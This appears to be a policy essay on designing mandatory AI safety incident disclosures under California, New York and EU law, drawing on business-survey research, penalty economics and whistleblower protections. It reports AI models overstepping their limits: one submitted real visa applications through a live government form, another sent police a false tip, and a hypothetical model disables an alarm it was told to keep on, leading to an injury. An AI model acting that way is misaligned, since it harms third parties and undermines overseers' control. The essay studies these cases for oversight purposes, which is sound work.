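# Designing mandatory AI safety disclosures that firms will answer accurately

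## What AI developers must disclose, and how an answer can be wrong

Mandatory AI safety disclosures are statements that AI companies must by law make, to a government office or the public, about the dangers of the systems they build. California enacted such a law in September 2025, New York and Illinois have followed, and the European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. Legislators require disclosure largely to gather evidence, because companies hold much of the technical knowledge about their own models. Legislators risk locking in the wrong rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of the Californian law, call this an evidence dilemma and see disclosure as a way to ease it. Later rules will be based on these disclosures, so their accuracy matters.

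A disclosure form is a set of questions, with definitions and instructions, that a law requires companies to answer. It may be a web portal, a template or a list of headings for a document that the company publishes. Companies give three kinds of answer in these forms.

In an incident report, a company tells an authority about something that went wrong. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026 that a model under test had submitted real US visa applications. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and used the live form on a State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.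 Probably no state law required this, since the state definitions of an incident mostly involve death, injury or very large damage.

Capability disclosures describe what a model can do and how dangerous that might be. Before a large Californian developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk. For example, the company might report whether the model gave expert-level help in making a biological weapon when tested, and to what extent outside evaluators took part.

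Compute declarations concern training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The US state laws apply to firms that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Neither California's list of required items nor New York's includes the number itself, so a firm indicates only whether it is above the threshold, by filing or not filing. Both laws also count later fine-tuning. If a firm uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and another 3 × 10^25 in fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the firm owes reports that it would not owe for the original run alone.

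### Who must tell what to whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must notify the appropriate police or public safety authority within 24 hours.

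The statute requires an incident report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A company that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. Large developers must also send the Office an internal-use summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company. It is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Developers submit both documents through one confidential portal, which, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, also takes reports from the public.

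Californians cannot obtain these filings under the state's public records law, but from 1 January 2027 the Office will publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, borrows much of this wording. It was signed in December 2025, received its final amendment in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The most visible difference is that a frontier developer has 72 hours to report an incident. California's reporting period begins when the company discovers the incident, whereas New York's begins when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This leaves less room to put off a determination as evidence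 accumulates.

Otherwise, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for a New York report as California requires. A company reporting one incident in both states will therefore answer the same questions twice, within three days for New York and within fifteen for California. It will know much more the second time, so its two reports may disagree even if both are honest.

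New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register there by 1 January by filing a disclosure statement, which they renew every two years or when ownership changes. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement covers addresses, significant owners and contacts, but not models. DIGIT can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the form may grow. DIGIT's own anonymised annual reports start in January 2028.

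Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The European Union imposes two separate duties on different companies. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Most of the large developers meet it by signing a Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, describes a series of reports: a first notice within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, an update at least every four weeks while the matter stays open, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The European form also requires more detail than the American ones. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident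 Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and the root cause. The Commission published a template with these headings on 4 November 2025, which companies can use to demonstrate compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

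Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and requires reports to go to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (September 2025) gave August 2026 as the start date. Two months later, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which would in practice delay Article 73 too.

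| Law | Who reports | To whom | First report due | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a safety authority, if life is at risk | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations) | DIGIT, Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours, to a safety authority, if life is at risk | 1 January 2027 |
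| EU AI Act, Article 55, with Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (from 10^25 operations) | European AI Office | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Code from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days at the latest, sooner after a death | August 2026 in the Commission's 2025 notice |

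The United States has no equivalent federal law, but it has a task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The visa applications prompted it to act, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, and in October its leaders told developers to disclose incidents immediately. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days for its work (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for building a system through which laboratories would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). A second meeting on 12 November discussed national standards for how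 developers report safety incidents, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) records no decision.

The existing federal guidance is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, lists ten practices, including preserving evidence and notifying the government. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. The agencies also invite reports of control near misses, which are events that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither term matches the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. The difference could matter because California and New York may each accept compliance with a federal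 regime in place of their own incident rules if it is at least as strict, and even a guidance document can qualify.

Three bills were before Congress at the start of December 2026, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and grant power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to check companies' claims, while the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act has included incident reporting from the beginning. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, its original version would have required incident reports from every developer above 10^26 operations, and an annual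 independent audit from larger ones as well. That version would also have overridden parts of state law, but the revised bill, like the other two, would leave stronger state laws in force. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### How an answer goes wrong

The simplest failure is that a company files no report. It may not have noticed the event, may have judged in good faith that it did not qualify, or may have chosen not to report it. A regulator cannot tell which from the missing report alone. If California's first annual report shows zero incidents, that could mean either that none occurred or that companies did not report them. The European code addresses part of the problem by requiring signatories to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give outside developers and users a way to report incidents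 to them.

Whether a report is late depends on when the deadline starts. In another episode that Anthropic disclosed, a model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September, and the department heard of it in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which fell before detection. Had this been a reportable incident, a deadline that ran from discovery would have covered little of that delay. The deadlines in California and New York depend on what the company knew and when, but the only date among the four required items is that of the incident. Unless the portals also ask for the date of discovery, officials cannot tell from a report whether it came on time.

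Item nonresponse occurs when a company returns a form but leaves a question blank or gives an unusable answer. For example, a firm might file within 72 hours but write only "under investigation" where it should explain why the incident qualifies. That answer may be accurate at the time, but because amended reports are optional, the state may never receive a fuller one.

An honest error is a wrong answer that a company gives without intending to mislead, because it misunderstood the question, lacked the records or guessed. The firm with 8 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 3 × 10^25 in fine-tuning could make such an error. If the fine-tuning team kept no tally, the firm's lawyers may see only the larger figure and sincerely conclude that the law does not apply to the firm.

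Strategic misreporting is a wrong, partial or missing answer that a company chooses for its own benefit. Another firm with identical numbers might leave out the fine-tuning on purpose. Neither firm would file, so the two cases would look the same to a regulator, and the evidence of intent would be in emails and meeting notes that no form collects. California's law makes this distinction. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Enforcers therefore have to find out why an answer was wrong, which is usually harder than finding out that it was.

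Definitional drift is a change over time in what a reported word or number covers. It can make a series of disclosures misleading even when every answer is correct. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. If legislators raise the threshold, fewer firms will report, and the incident count may fall without any model having become safer. Drift can also happen with no change in the statute, as companies settle on their own readings of a loose term. Cybersecurity offers a discouraging precedent. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that four years later there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

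An official who has only the file can see a missing answer, and can see a late one if the form records the right dates, but honest error, strategic misreporting and drift all look like ordinary answers. Most of these failures lower the incident count, because missed, misjudged or hidden incidents are left out and few firms have reason to invent one. Incident figures from a new reporting law are therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate, although short deadlines may raise them slightly if nervous companies report events that turn out not to qualify.

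### Checking the answer and checking the question

Verification is checking whether a particular firm's answer is true, while validation is checking whether a question measures what it is meant to for all the firms that answer it. People often use the words interchangeably, and in this field confusing them causes serious problems.

The fourth item on California's incident report requires a company to state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, but the statute's definitions do not include "internal use". Two developers could each have an unreleased model that breaks out of a test environment and causes a reportable injury. One might answer yes because the model was running on its own premises and no customer had access. The other might answer no because it takes internal use to mean staff using the model for their work, which excludes a test. An inspector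 who visited both companies and read the logs would find that each had answered truthfully under its own interpretation, yet the state's table of internal-use incidents would still be wrong. The error would show up only if someone asked both companies what they took the term to mean.

Even if legislators defined internal use so precisely that every firm read it the same way, a firm that did not want to draw attention to its research systems could still falsely tick "no". Better wording would not catch the false answer, but checking the firm's logs would.

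Verification usually means a record check, which compares the answer with documents or data about the same fact, such as server logs. For validation, a researcher might hold a cognitive interview, in which the person filling in the form explains as they go how they understood the question and where they found the answer. California's legislature touched on both in its instructions for the yearly review of definitions. The Department of Technology must consider how complex it is to determine whether a firm falls under the law, and whether parties other than the developer can verify this. The instructions cover only the threshold definitions, not the terms used in incident reports.

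Which kind of checking is worth funding depends on why firms misreport, and there are four views on that. Survey methodologists, who design and test questionnaires, hold that many wrong answers are caused by the question. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related point, arguing that AI rules can't be enforced until someone defines their key terms. The California and New York legislatures back their reporting duties with fines, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has created a unit to pursue violations, on the view that firms report truthfully when misreporting costs them more. Researchers at GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, look for ways to encourage candid, early reports. Like many people in aviation safety, they believe that reporters tell more when the law protects them. Auditors and their allies, including Singer and colleagues, maintain that a government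 should rely on a company's answer only to the extent that someone independent has checked it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes the same view and proposes grading outside audits by how much assurance they give.

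## The view that wrong answers start with the question

Bavdaz (2010) recounts in *Sources of Measurement Errors in Business Surveys* that statisticians used to expect fewer wrong answers from businesses than from households, because company staff seemed more competent and better equipped. When researchers began visiting firms to ask how they had filled in their forms, they found many errors, often made by people who were trying to answer correctly. Survey methodologists concluded that an agency that receives a wrong answer should examine the question before it suspects the firm.

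### How a company produces an answer

The usual starting point is a model, published by the psychologist Roger Tourangeau in 1984, of how one person answers a question. In four stages, the person works out what the question means (comprehension), gathers the relevant information (retrieval), decides whether it fits the question (judgement), and states an answer, perhaps editing it to look better (response). Suppose an interviewer asks a man how often he saw a doctor last year. He may wonder whether a nurse counts, forget a visit in February, include one from the December before, or lower the number out of embarrassment.

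Unlike a person, a company has no single memory to search. In *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys*, Willimack and Nichols extended Tourangeau's model after Census Bureau researchers visited 30 large American companies in 1998 and 1999. They kept its four stages and added three steps before them, in which the firm creates records, picks a respondent and sets priorities, and one after, in which someone approves the release of the answer.

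Firms record what they need to run the business, satisfy regulators and follow accounting standards. Many of the 30 firms had no record of which county each of their sites was in, although the Economic Census, a count of American businesses taken every five years, required it. Transport and telephone companies did not divide revenue by location because no manager needed the figure. Rewording a question cannot help firms report information they never recorded.

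The firm also decides who answers, even if the agency addresses the form to a particular person. Some companies gave the form to a new employee as a training exercise. Staff changed jobs so often that the researchers rarely met anyone who had completed two Economic Censuses in a row. Firms put requests from management and investors first and ranked requests from statistical agencies fifth out of six. Willimack and Nichols argue that a low-priority task gets less attention at every later stage. An AI incident report would probably rank higher, since a firm can be fined over it, but staff would still have to complete it while handling product launches and the incident itself.

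Misunderstandings were often about which part of the company the question covered. Nearly all respondents decided this from the mailing label, so when two firms had merged and the label carried only one of the old names, they reported for only that part. Retrieving the data created more chances for misunderstanding. The person with the form often lacked access to the data and asked colleagues by telephone or email, usually rewording the question. Each colleague then had to understand the request, search for the data and judge what to answer.

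At the judgement stage, staff who could not find a figure tended to estimate it rather than leave a blank. Some divided revenue among sites in proportion to payroll, and the Census Bureau did not always know they had done so. One company reported product lines worth large sums as zero because the form required each line's share of revenue as a whole percentage. Finally, senior staff compared the form with the firm's public filings before releasing it. This catches mistakes, but it can also lead a firm to replace an accurate figure with one that matches its filings.

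Willimack and Nichols studied large companies and mostly numerical questions, and leave open whether the model fits smaller firms or other kinds of question. An AI incident report consists largely of explanations, so the model can suggest where errors might arise but cannot predict how many.

### What researchers found when they asked employers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official US employment figures, has studied its own forms in this way since at least the 1990s. In *Designing Establishment Survey Questionnaires*, Phipps, Butani and Chun describe how the bureau's researchers combined focus groups, pretests, analyses of document design and response analysis surveys, in which an agency asks firms how they produced answers they have already filed. Each method helped reduce different errors.

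In a 1996 telephone survey of newly registered employers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics wanted the number of employees in the pay period that included the 12th of the month, a standard measure for its economists. Goldenberg, Levin and colleagues (1997) report in *Procedures for Reducing Measurement Error in Establishment Surveys* that 8 of 20 respondents had difficulty with the pay-period questions in the second pretest. The team then asked for the day the current pay period began instead of its first date, and only 8 of 62 respondents had difficulty in the next pretest.

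The improvement did not last. Coders listened to 91 recordings from the first month of the live survey and found that 75 percent of respondents were confused about how their current pay period related to the one containing the 12th. This rate is only roughly comparable with the pretest rate because the team measured difficulty differently in the pretests. Instead of asking employers to work out how the periods related, interviewers then asked when the pay period began and ended and how often the firm paid its staff, and a computer identified the right period. Goldenberg and colleagues give no figures for how well the new method worked.

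In the same project, employers used their own definitions. In the first pretest, 6 of 26 respondents gave contradictory reasons for registering, such as having both bought a business and opened a new one. To an owner, a shop bought last month is a new business, but to the Bureau it is an old business with a new owner. The researchers replaced the single idea of a "new business" with separate questions about starting a business and buying one.

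The Bureau found similar disagreements in the pilot of its survey of job openings and staff turnover. Goldenberg and Phillips, in *Now That the Study Is Over, What Did You Really Tell Us?*, interviewed 11 employers as the year-long pilot was ending. Only four had clearly reported employment for the correct pay period. One small employer had given the number of staff on the day of the interviewer's call. The employers also disagreed about whether a job is open when its holder has given notice but not yet left. Four or five said it was not, while more than half counted it because they knew they would have to fill it. Both readings are sensible, but a total that combines them has no clear meaning.

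The Bureau rewrote the form to explain that a job had to be able to start within 30 days, whether or not the employer had found a candidate. It also cut the minimum length of a reportable layoff from over 30 days to over 7, because employers had been forced to wait a month to know whether a layoff counted. It gave schools their own version because some had left out teachers who were under contract but unpaid in the summer. Goldenberg and Phillips attribute the overwhelming majority of the errors they found to poor communication. However, that finding rests on only eleven interviews, and a misunderstanding did not always produce a wrong number. Most of the employers who used the wrong pay period had so little turnover that the right one would have given the same count.

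*Response Analysis Survey*, by Fairman, Applebaum and colleagues, covers a much larger group. Two of the Bureau's programmes collect monthly employment counts that should generally be identical for any given workplace. In 2008 the Bureau asked 3,000 workplaces whose two sets of counts showed large seasonal differences to explain the differences. The causes included inconsistent reference periods and definitions, and differences in who prepared each report and where. An AI developer that reports one incident to both California and New York could contradict itself in the same way if its legal team files one report and its security team files the other.

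*Not Willing, Not Able*, by Giesen and Hak, gives a rough error rate for a national business survey in the Netherlands. They went through ten completed forms with the people who had filled them in and found that 23 percent of the items were wrong. Errors were most common where the question did not match the data the firm had. One respondent complained of spending days working out quantities of steel and copper wire that the firm did not record. The statistics office then cut the number of items and placed the remaining instructions beside the questions. Firms replied sooner and found the task less burdensome, but Giesen and Hak had not yet measured whether the answers were more accurate. There is therefore stronger evidence that firms misread questions than that rewriting the questions makes the answers accurate.

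### One incident date, four people

The date of an incident can be unclear even when nobody wants to hide anything, though it looks like the easiest of the four items on California's incident report. Suppose that in 2027 a developer lets an unreleased model manage the cooling system in one of its buildings. At 11 p.m. on Thursday 4 March, the model switches off an alarm it had been told to leave alone. On Monday 8 March a pipe bursts, no alarm sounds, and hot water burns a technician. On Friday 12 March the safety team connects the two events, and the company's lawyers agree that it must report.

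An engineer looks up when the model disabled the alarm. The server logs use Coordinated Universal Time, which is eight hours ahead of California in early March, so she writes down 5 March although it was still 4 March in California. The answer has already changed at the record stage, because engineers set up the logs to trace faults and had no reason to think about a state form.

She passes her note to the safety team, which enters the case in its tracking software. The software dates each case by the day someone opened it, so the record is now dated 12 March.

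A lawyer filling in the form emails the safety team to ask when the incident happened, without using the legal term "critical safety incident". A colleague copies 12 March from the tracker. The lawyer then rereads the law, decides that there was no critical safety incident until someone was hurt, and changes the date to 8 March. This is a judgement, and another lawyer might have chosen the day the model disobeyed.

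Before the report is released, an executive compares it with the company's public statement, which gives only 12 March, the day staff identified the problem. He asks for the dates to match. The lawyer agrees, since the day of discovery also seems a fair reading of the question and the form has room for one date and no explanation. The company reports 12 March to California. An official reading the file would conclude that the company caught the problem the day it occurred, but the model had disabled the alarm eight days earlier.

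Designers can sometimes steer a question to the person who knows the answer. The Census Bureau divided a survey of business research into coloured sections, each with a title page describing who in the company should complete it. For *Establishment Respondents as Survey Managers*, Tuttle conducted 53 interviews at 47 companies that had returned the form. The sections on staff and patents usually reached the right departments. But finance staff often completed the research management section themselves, even though the designers had put its hardest questions first to discourage them. On an AI safety form, a lawyer might likewise fill in a technical section to avoid troubling the engineers.

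### Five rules for wording

Several rules for writing questions follow from this research. The AI items that illustrate them are invented.

Each question should cover one fact. *Questionnaire Design Guidelines for Establishment Surveys* (Morrison, Dillman and Christian, 2010) describes a study in which farmers had to report how many cattle they brought to market. The question contained three key pieces of information, and only 15 percent of the farmers considered all three. They knew the terms but lost track in the long introduction. A bad question for AI firms would be "Describe any unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it, its cause, and any harm." A firm could write a page about the access and forget the harm. It would be better to ask "Did anyone obtain a copy of the model without permission?", "Did the model act against an instruction?" and "Was anyone injured?" as separate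 questions. This makes the form longer, and Giesen and Hak warn that long forms discourage effort, so firms should be able to answer "no" and skip the follow-up questions.

Terms should correspond to records that the firm keeps. Accountants in the Census Bureau's interviews had little trouble with items that followed accounting standards, because the profession shares those definitions. AI developers have no equally settled vocabulary for incidents. The question "Was the incident associated with internal use of a frontier model?" matches no obvious log entry. "Did a customer, an employee or an automated test start the session in which the model acted?" is better, because a developer that logs its sessions can look up the answer. Agencies can sometimes influence what firms record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics persuaded makers of payroll software to include data that one of its programmes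 collects, and a state office could publish its questions early enough for developers to start logging the right facts.

Instructions should go where the respondent is already looking. A 2002 survey of freight asked businesses to count their shipments but put part of the definition of a shipment in a separate booklet. Businesses used their own idea of a shipment and reported too few. For the 2007 survey, the designers put the critical points immediately before the question. A disclosure item that read "Number of control near misses this quarter (see Annex B for definitions)" would repeat the 2002 mistake. A better item would put a one-sentence definition directly above the answer box and turn an easily missed instruction into a second question: "Does this number include events in tests designed to provoke them?" Morrison and colleagues describe a survey of foreign investment that replaced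 its instructions on which parts of a company to include with numbered questions. Respondents had rarely read the instructions, but they answered the questions and reported accurate data.

Every date on a form needs a stated reference point. Instead of "Date of incident", a form could have separate boxes for when the model's action began, when the harm occurred, and when an employee first connected the two, all in California time. The developer with the broken alarm would enter 4, 8 and 12 March instead of having to choose one. The portal could calculate the filing deadline, much as the Bureau's computer identified the pay period, and display it as a calendar date. Companies told Willimack and Nichols that they disliked deadlines set a number of days after receipt, because a form may move around the firm before it reaches the right person.

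A firm should be able to answer "not known yet". New York gives firms only 72 hours to report, and company staff tend to estimate when they cannot find an answer. A compulsory box headed "Cause of the incident" therefore encourages guessing, and in California, where amendments are optional, a guess may never be corrected. A better item would offer "established", "suspected" and "not known yet", and ask firms that choose the last for the date by which they expect to know. Some firms would use this option to delay an awkward answer, but officials could at least hold them to the date, which they cannot do if the box is left blank. This recommendation is inferred from the tendency of staff to guess, so it has less direct support than the advice on instructions and complex questions.

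### Firms that would rather not answer

The main objection to the methodologists is that clear questions do not stop a firm that wants to hide something. Employment surveys are a poor test of this, because an employer gains little by misstating its job openings. The companies that Willimack and Nichols visited said most of the requested data were already public. An AI developer that reports an injury, by contrast, may face an investigation, a lawsuit and bad publicity.

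Workplace injury records are a closer comparison. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that employers may leave injuries unrecorded because they fear higher compensation costs or losing contracts. More than a third of the health practitioners it surveyed had been pressured to give inadequate treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded. People who apply such pressure know the rules well enough to work around them, so clearer rules would not stop them. GAO also found that some record-keepers did not understand the requirements, so the records can contain both honest errors and deliberate omissions.

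The way the methodologists find errors may also make honest error look more common than it is. Giesen and Hak identified wrong items by discussing the forms with the people who had completed them. Someone who had concealed a fact on the form would probably conceal it in the interview as well, so these interviews mostly reveal the errors that people are willing to admit.

Still, some of the people Giesen and Hak interviewed admitted to knowingly misreporting. They often assumed that one figure would not matter to the national total, and they guessed or entered figures they knew were wrong because the correct calculation was too much work. A simpler question can remove that motive, and a busy AI safety team may well misreport for the same reasons as a Dutch accounts department. Simplifying the question would not reduce a developer's fear of a lawsuit.

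Clear wording also makes deliberate falsehoods easier to prove. If a form has one box for "date of incident", a developer that wants to look vigilant can enter the day of discovery and defend it as a reasonable reading under California's good-faith exemption. If the form has a separate box for the day the model's action began, the developer must either give the damaging date or enter one that doesn't match its own server logs. Clear wording doesn't help when a firm decides not to file, because officials can then learn of the incident only from someone else.

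## The view that penalties make reports truthful

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that people weigh what they gain by breaking a rule against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. On this view, an AI developer will report an incident truthfully if the expected penalty for hiding it is greater than the gain. A government can therefore encourage truthful reports by raising the fine or by making hidden incidents more likely to be discovered.

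### What hiding an incident costs

Let *p* be the chance that the authorities discover a hidden incident, *F* the fine, and *C* what the firm loses by reporting. A firm that cares only about money conceals the incident when *p* × *F* is less than *C*.

Suppose a model has injured someone just as its developer is about to sign a federal contract worth $20 million in profit. Incident reports to California are confidential, but the state may share them with the federal government, so the developer expects to lose the contract if it reports the injury. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Even if the state were certain to discover the incident a few years later, after the developer had collected the profit, hiding it would cost at most $1 million, while reporting it would cost $20 million. A court might also find that the developer had made a false statement and departed from its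 own safety framework, but three violations would still cost at most $3 million.

Late amendments to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Even the original maximum would not have deterred this developer. If the state discovered one hidden incident in five, the fine would have to reach $100 million before reporting became cheaper than hiding the incident.

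New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the developer would conceal the incident there too. The limit is much higher in the European Union, where Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, and reporting would be less expensive on average than concealing if the chance of discovery were above about 7 percent.

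These calculations assume that the developer keeps the contract after the concealment is discovered. If the customer would cancel and recover its money, discovery costs the developer the fine and the $20 million. It then conceals only when *p* × (*F* + *C*) is less than *C*, so reporting is worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches *C* / (*F* + *C*).

| Maximum fine | Chance of discovery needed if the firm keeps the contract | Chance needed if it loses the contract on discovery |
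|---|---|---|
| California, and New York for a first violation: $1 million | No chance is high enough | 95% |
| New York, later violations: $3 million | No chance is high enough | 87% |
| California before the late amendments: $10 million | No chance is high enough | 67% |
| EU, for a turnover of $10 billion: $300 million | 7% | 6% |

A small fine can work, but only if the firm is nearly sure that the incident will come out anyway. The American fines add little to the pressure from the customer.

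SB 53 gives the state less leverage over small developers because its penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect them. A developer with $400 million in revenue that withholds a required report breaks the law but faces no fine under it. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

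Becker's reasoning also treats a company as a single person. An executive who hides an incident to protect a product launch may collect a bonus and leave before regulators impose any fine, and the shareholders will pay it. A fine on the company affects that executive only if the company makes the executive pay part of it.

### A lower penalty for firms that come forward

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), asked what happens when a government charges less to offenders who report themselves. If a regulator fines factories $10 million for a chemical spill but catches only one in five, each spill costs a factory $2 million in fines on average. If the regulator then offers to charge slightly less than $2 million to any factory that reports its own spill, reporting becomes slightly cheaper on average than staying silent.

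Factories have almost as much reason to prevent spills as before, because each spill still costs them about $2 million, but the regulator no longer has to track down the factories that report. Kaplow and Shavell also point out that a risk-averse firm is better off with a certain, moderate charge than with a small chance of a very large one.

The result depends on several assumptions. The factory must know that it has had a spill and have a fair idea of its chances of getting caught. The regulator must keep looking for unreported spills, since otherwise the discount is worth nothing. And the charge must be the only cost of reporting. The last assumption fails for the developer. If a report loses it a $20 million contract, a discount on a $1 million fine cannot make up for the loss. The state would then have to raise the penalty for concealment or reduce the cost of reporting.

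SB 53 contains little of this design. It sets no penalty for an incident itself, so reporting one cannot earn a reduced penalty for it. But a report may reveal that the firm departed from its published safety framework, which is a separate violation. The statute bases the size of a penalty on the severity of the violation and offers no reduction for coming forward. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme also differs from the immunity that aviation regulators offer, because under the scheme those who report still pay roughly what they would have expected to pay by staying silent.

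### False statements and the good-faith exemption

Filing a false report and failing to file a report are different violations. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements by any frontier developer about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and by a large developer about whether it follows its own framework.

Legislators added the good-faith exemption in the same late amendments that cut the fine. The exemption requires a statement to be reasonable as well as made in good faith. A compliance officer who writes "no incidents this quarter" without asking any of the technical teams may sincerely believe it, but a court could easily find the statement unreasonable. An officer who asked every team leader in writing, and received one wrong answer, has a much better defence. Firms therefore have a reason to record how they reached each answer, which would also help anyone who later checked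 it.

The exemption makes fines less likely, because the Attorney General may have to overcome this defence after proving that a statement was false. Without the exemption, though, firms would have good reason to say as little as possible. Similarly, under the European rule, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Both rules therefore allow fines for careless answers but not for careful mistakes.

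California's ban on false statements may not cover some inaccurate reporting. A firm that leaves fine-tuning out of its training compute, concludes that it is below the threshold and files nothing has made no statement to the state. Even if it published the low figure, its lawyers could argue that a count of arithmetic operations is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

Outsiders can help enforce rules about published documents. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Whether or not the accusation was right, the group could make it because the framework was public. Outsiders can't check a confidential incident report in this way.

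### Whistleblowers and the chance of discovery

Employees are the most likely source of information about a hidden incident, because several of them will usually know of it. If five people know, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance that at least one tells falls to 23 percent. In practice colleagues influence one another, so one dismissal could silence all five.

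SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They are protected even if they are wrong, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

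The procedural rules favour the employee. Once employees show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors at least once a quarter.

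Legislators removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed, although contractors may see as much as employees do. An engineer who has no safety duties but comes across a hidden incident has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, covers contractors as well as current and former employees.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to say why someone lost a job. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety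 concerns or speaking out.

The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with the evaluators at METR, and that talking to them was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

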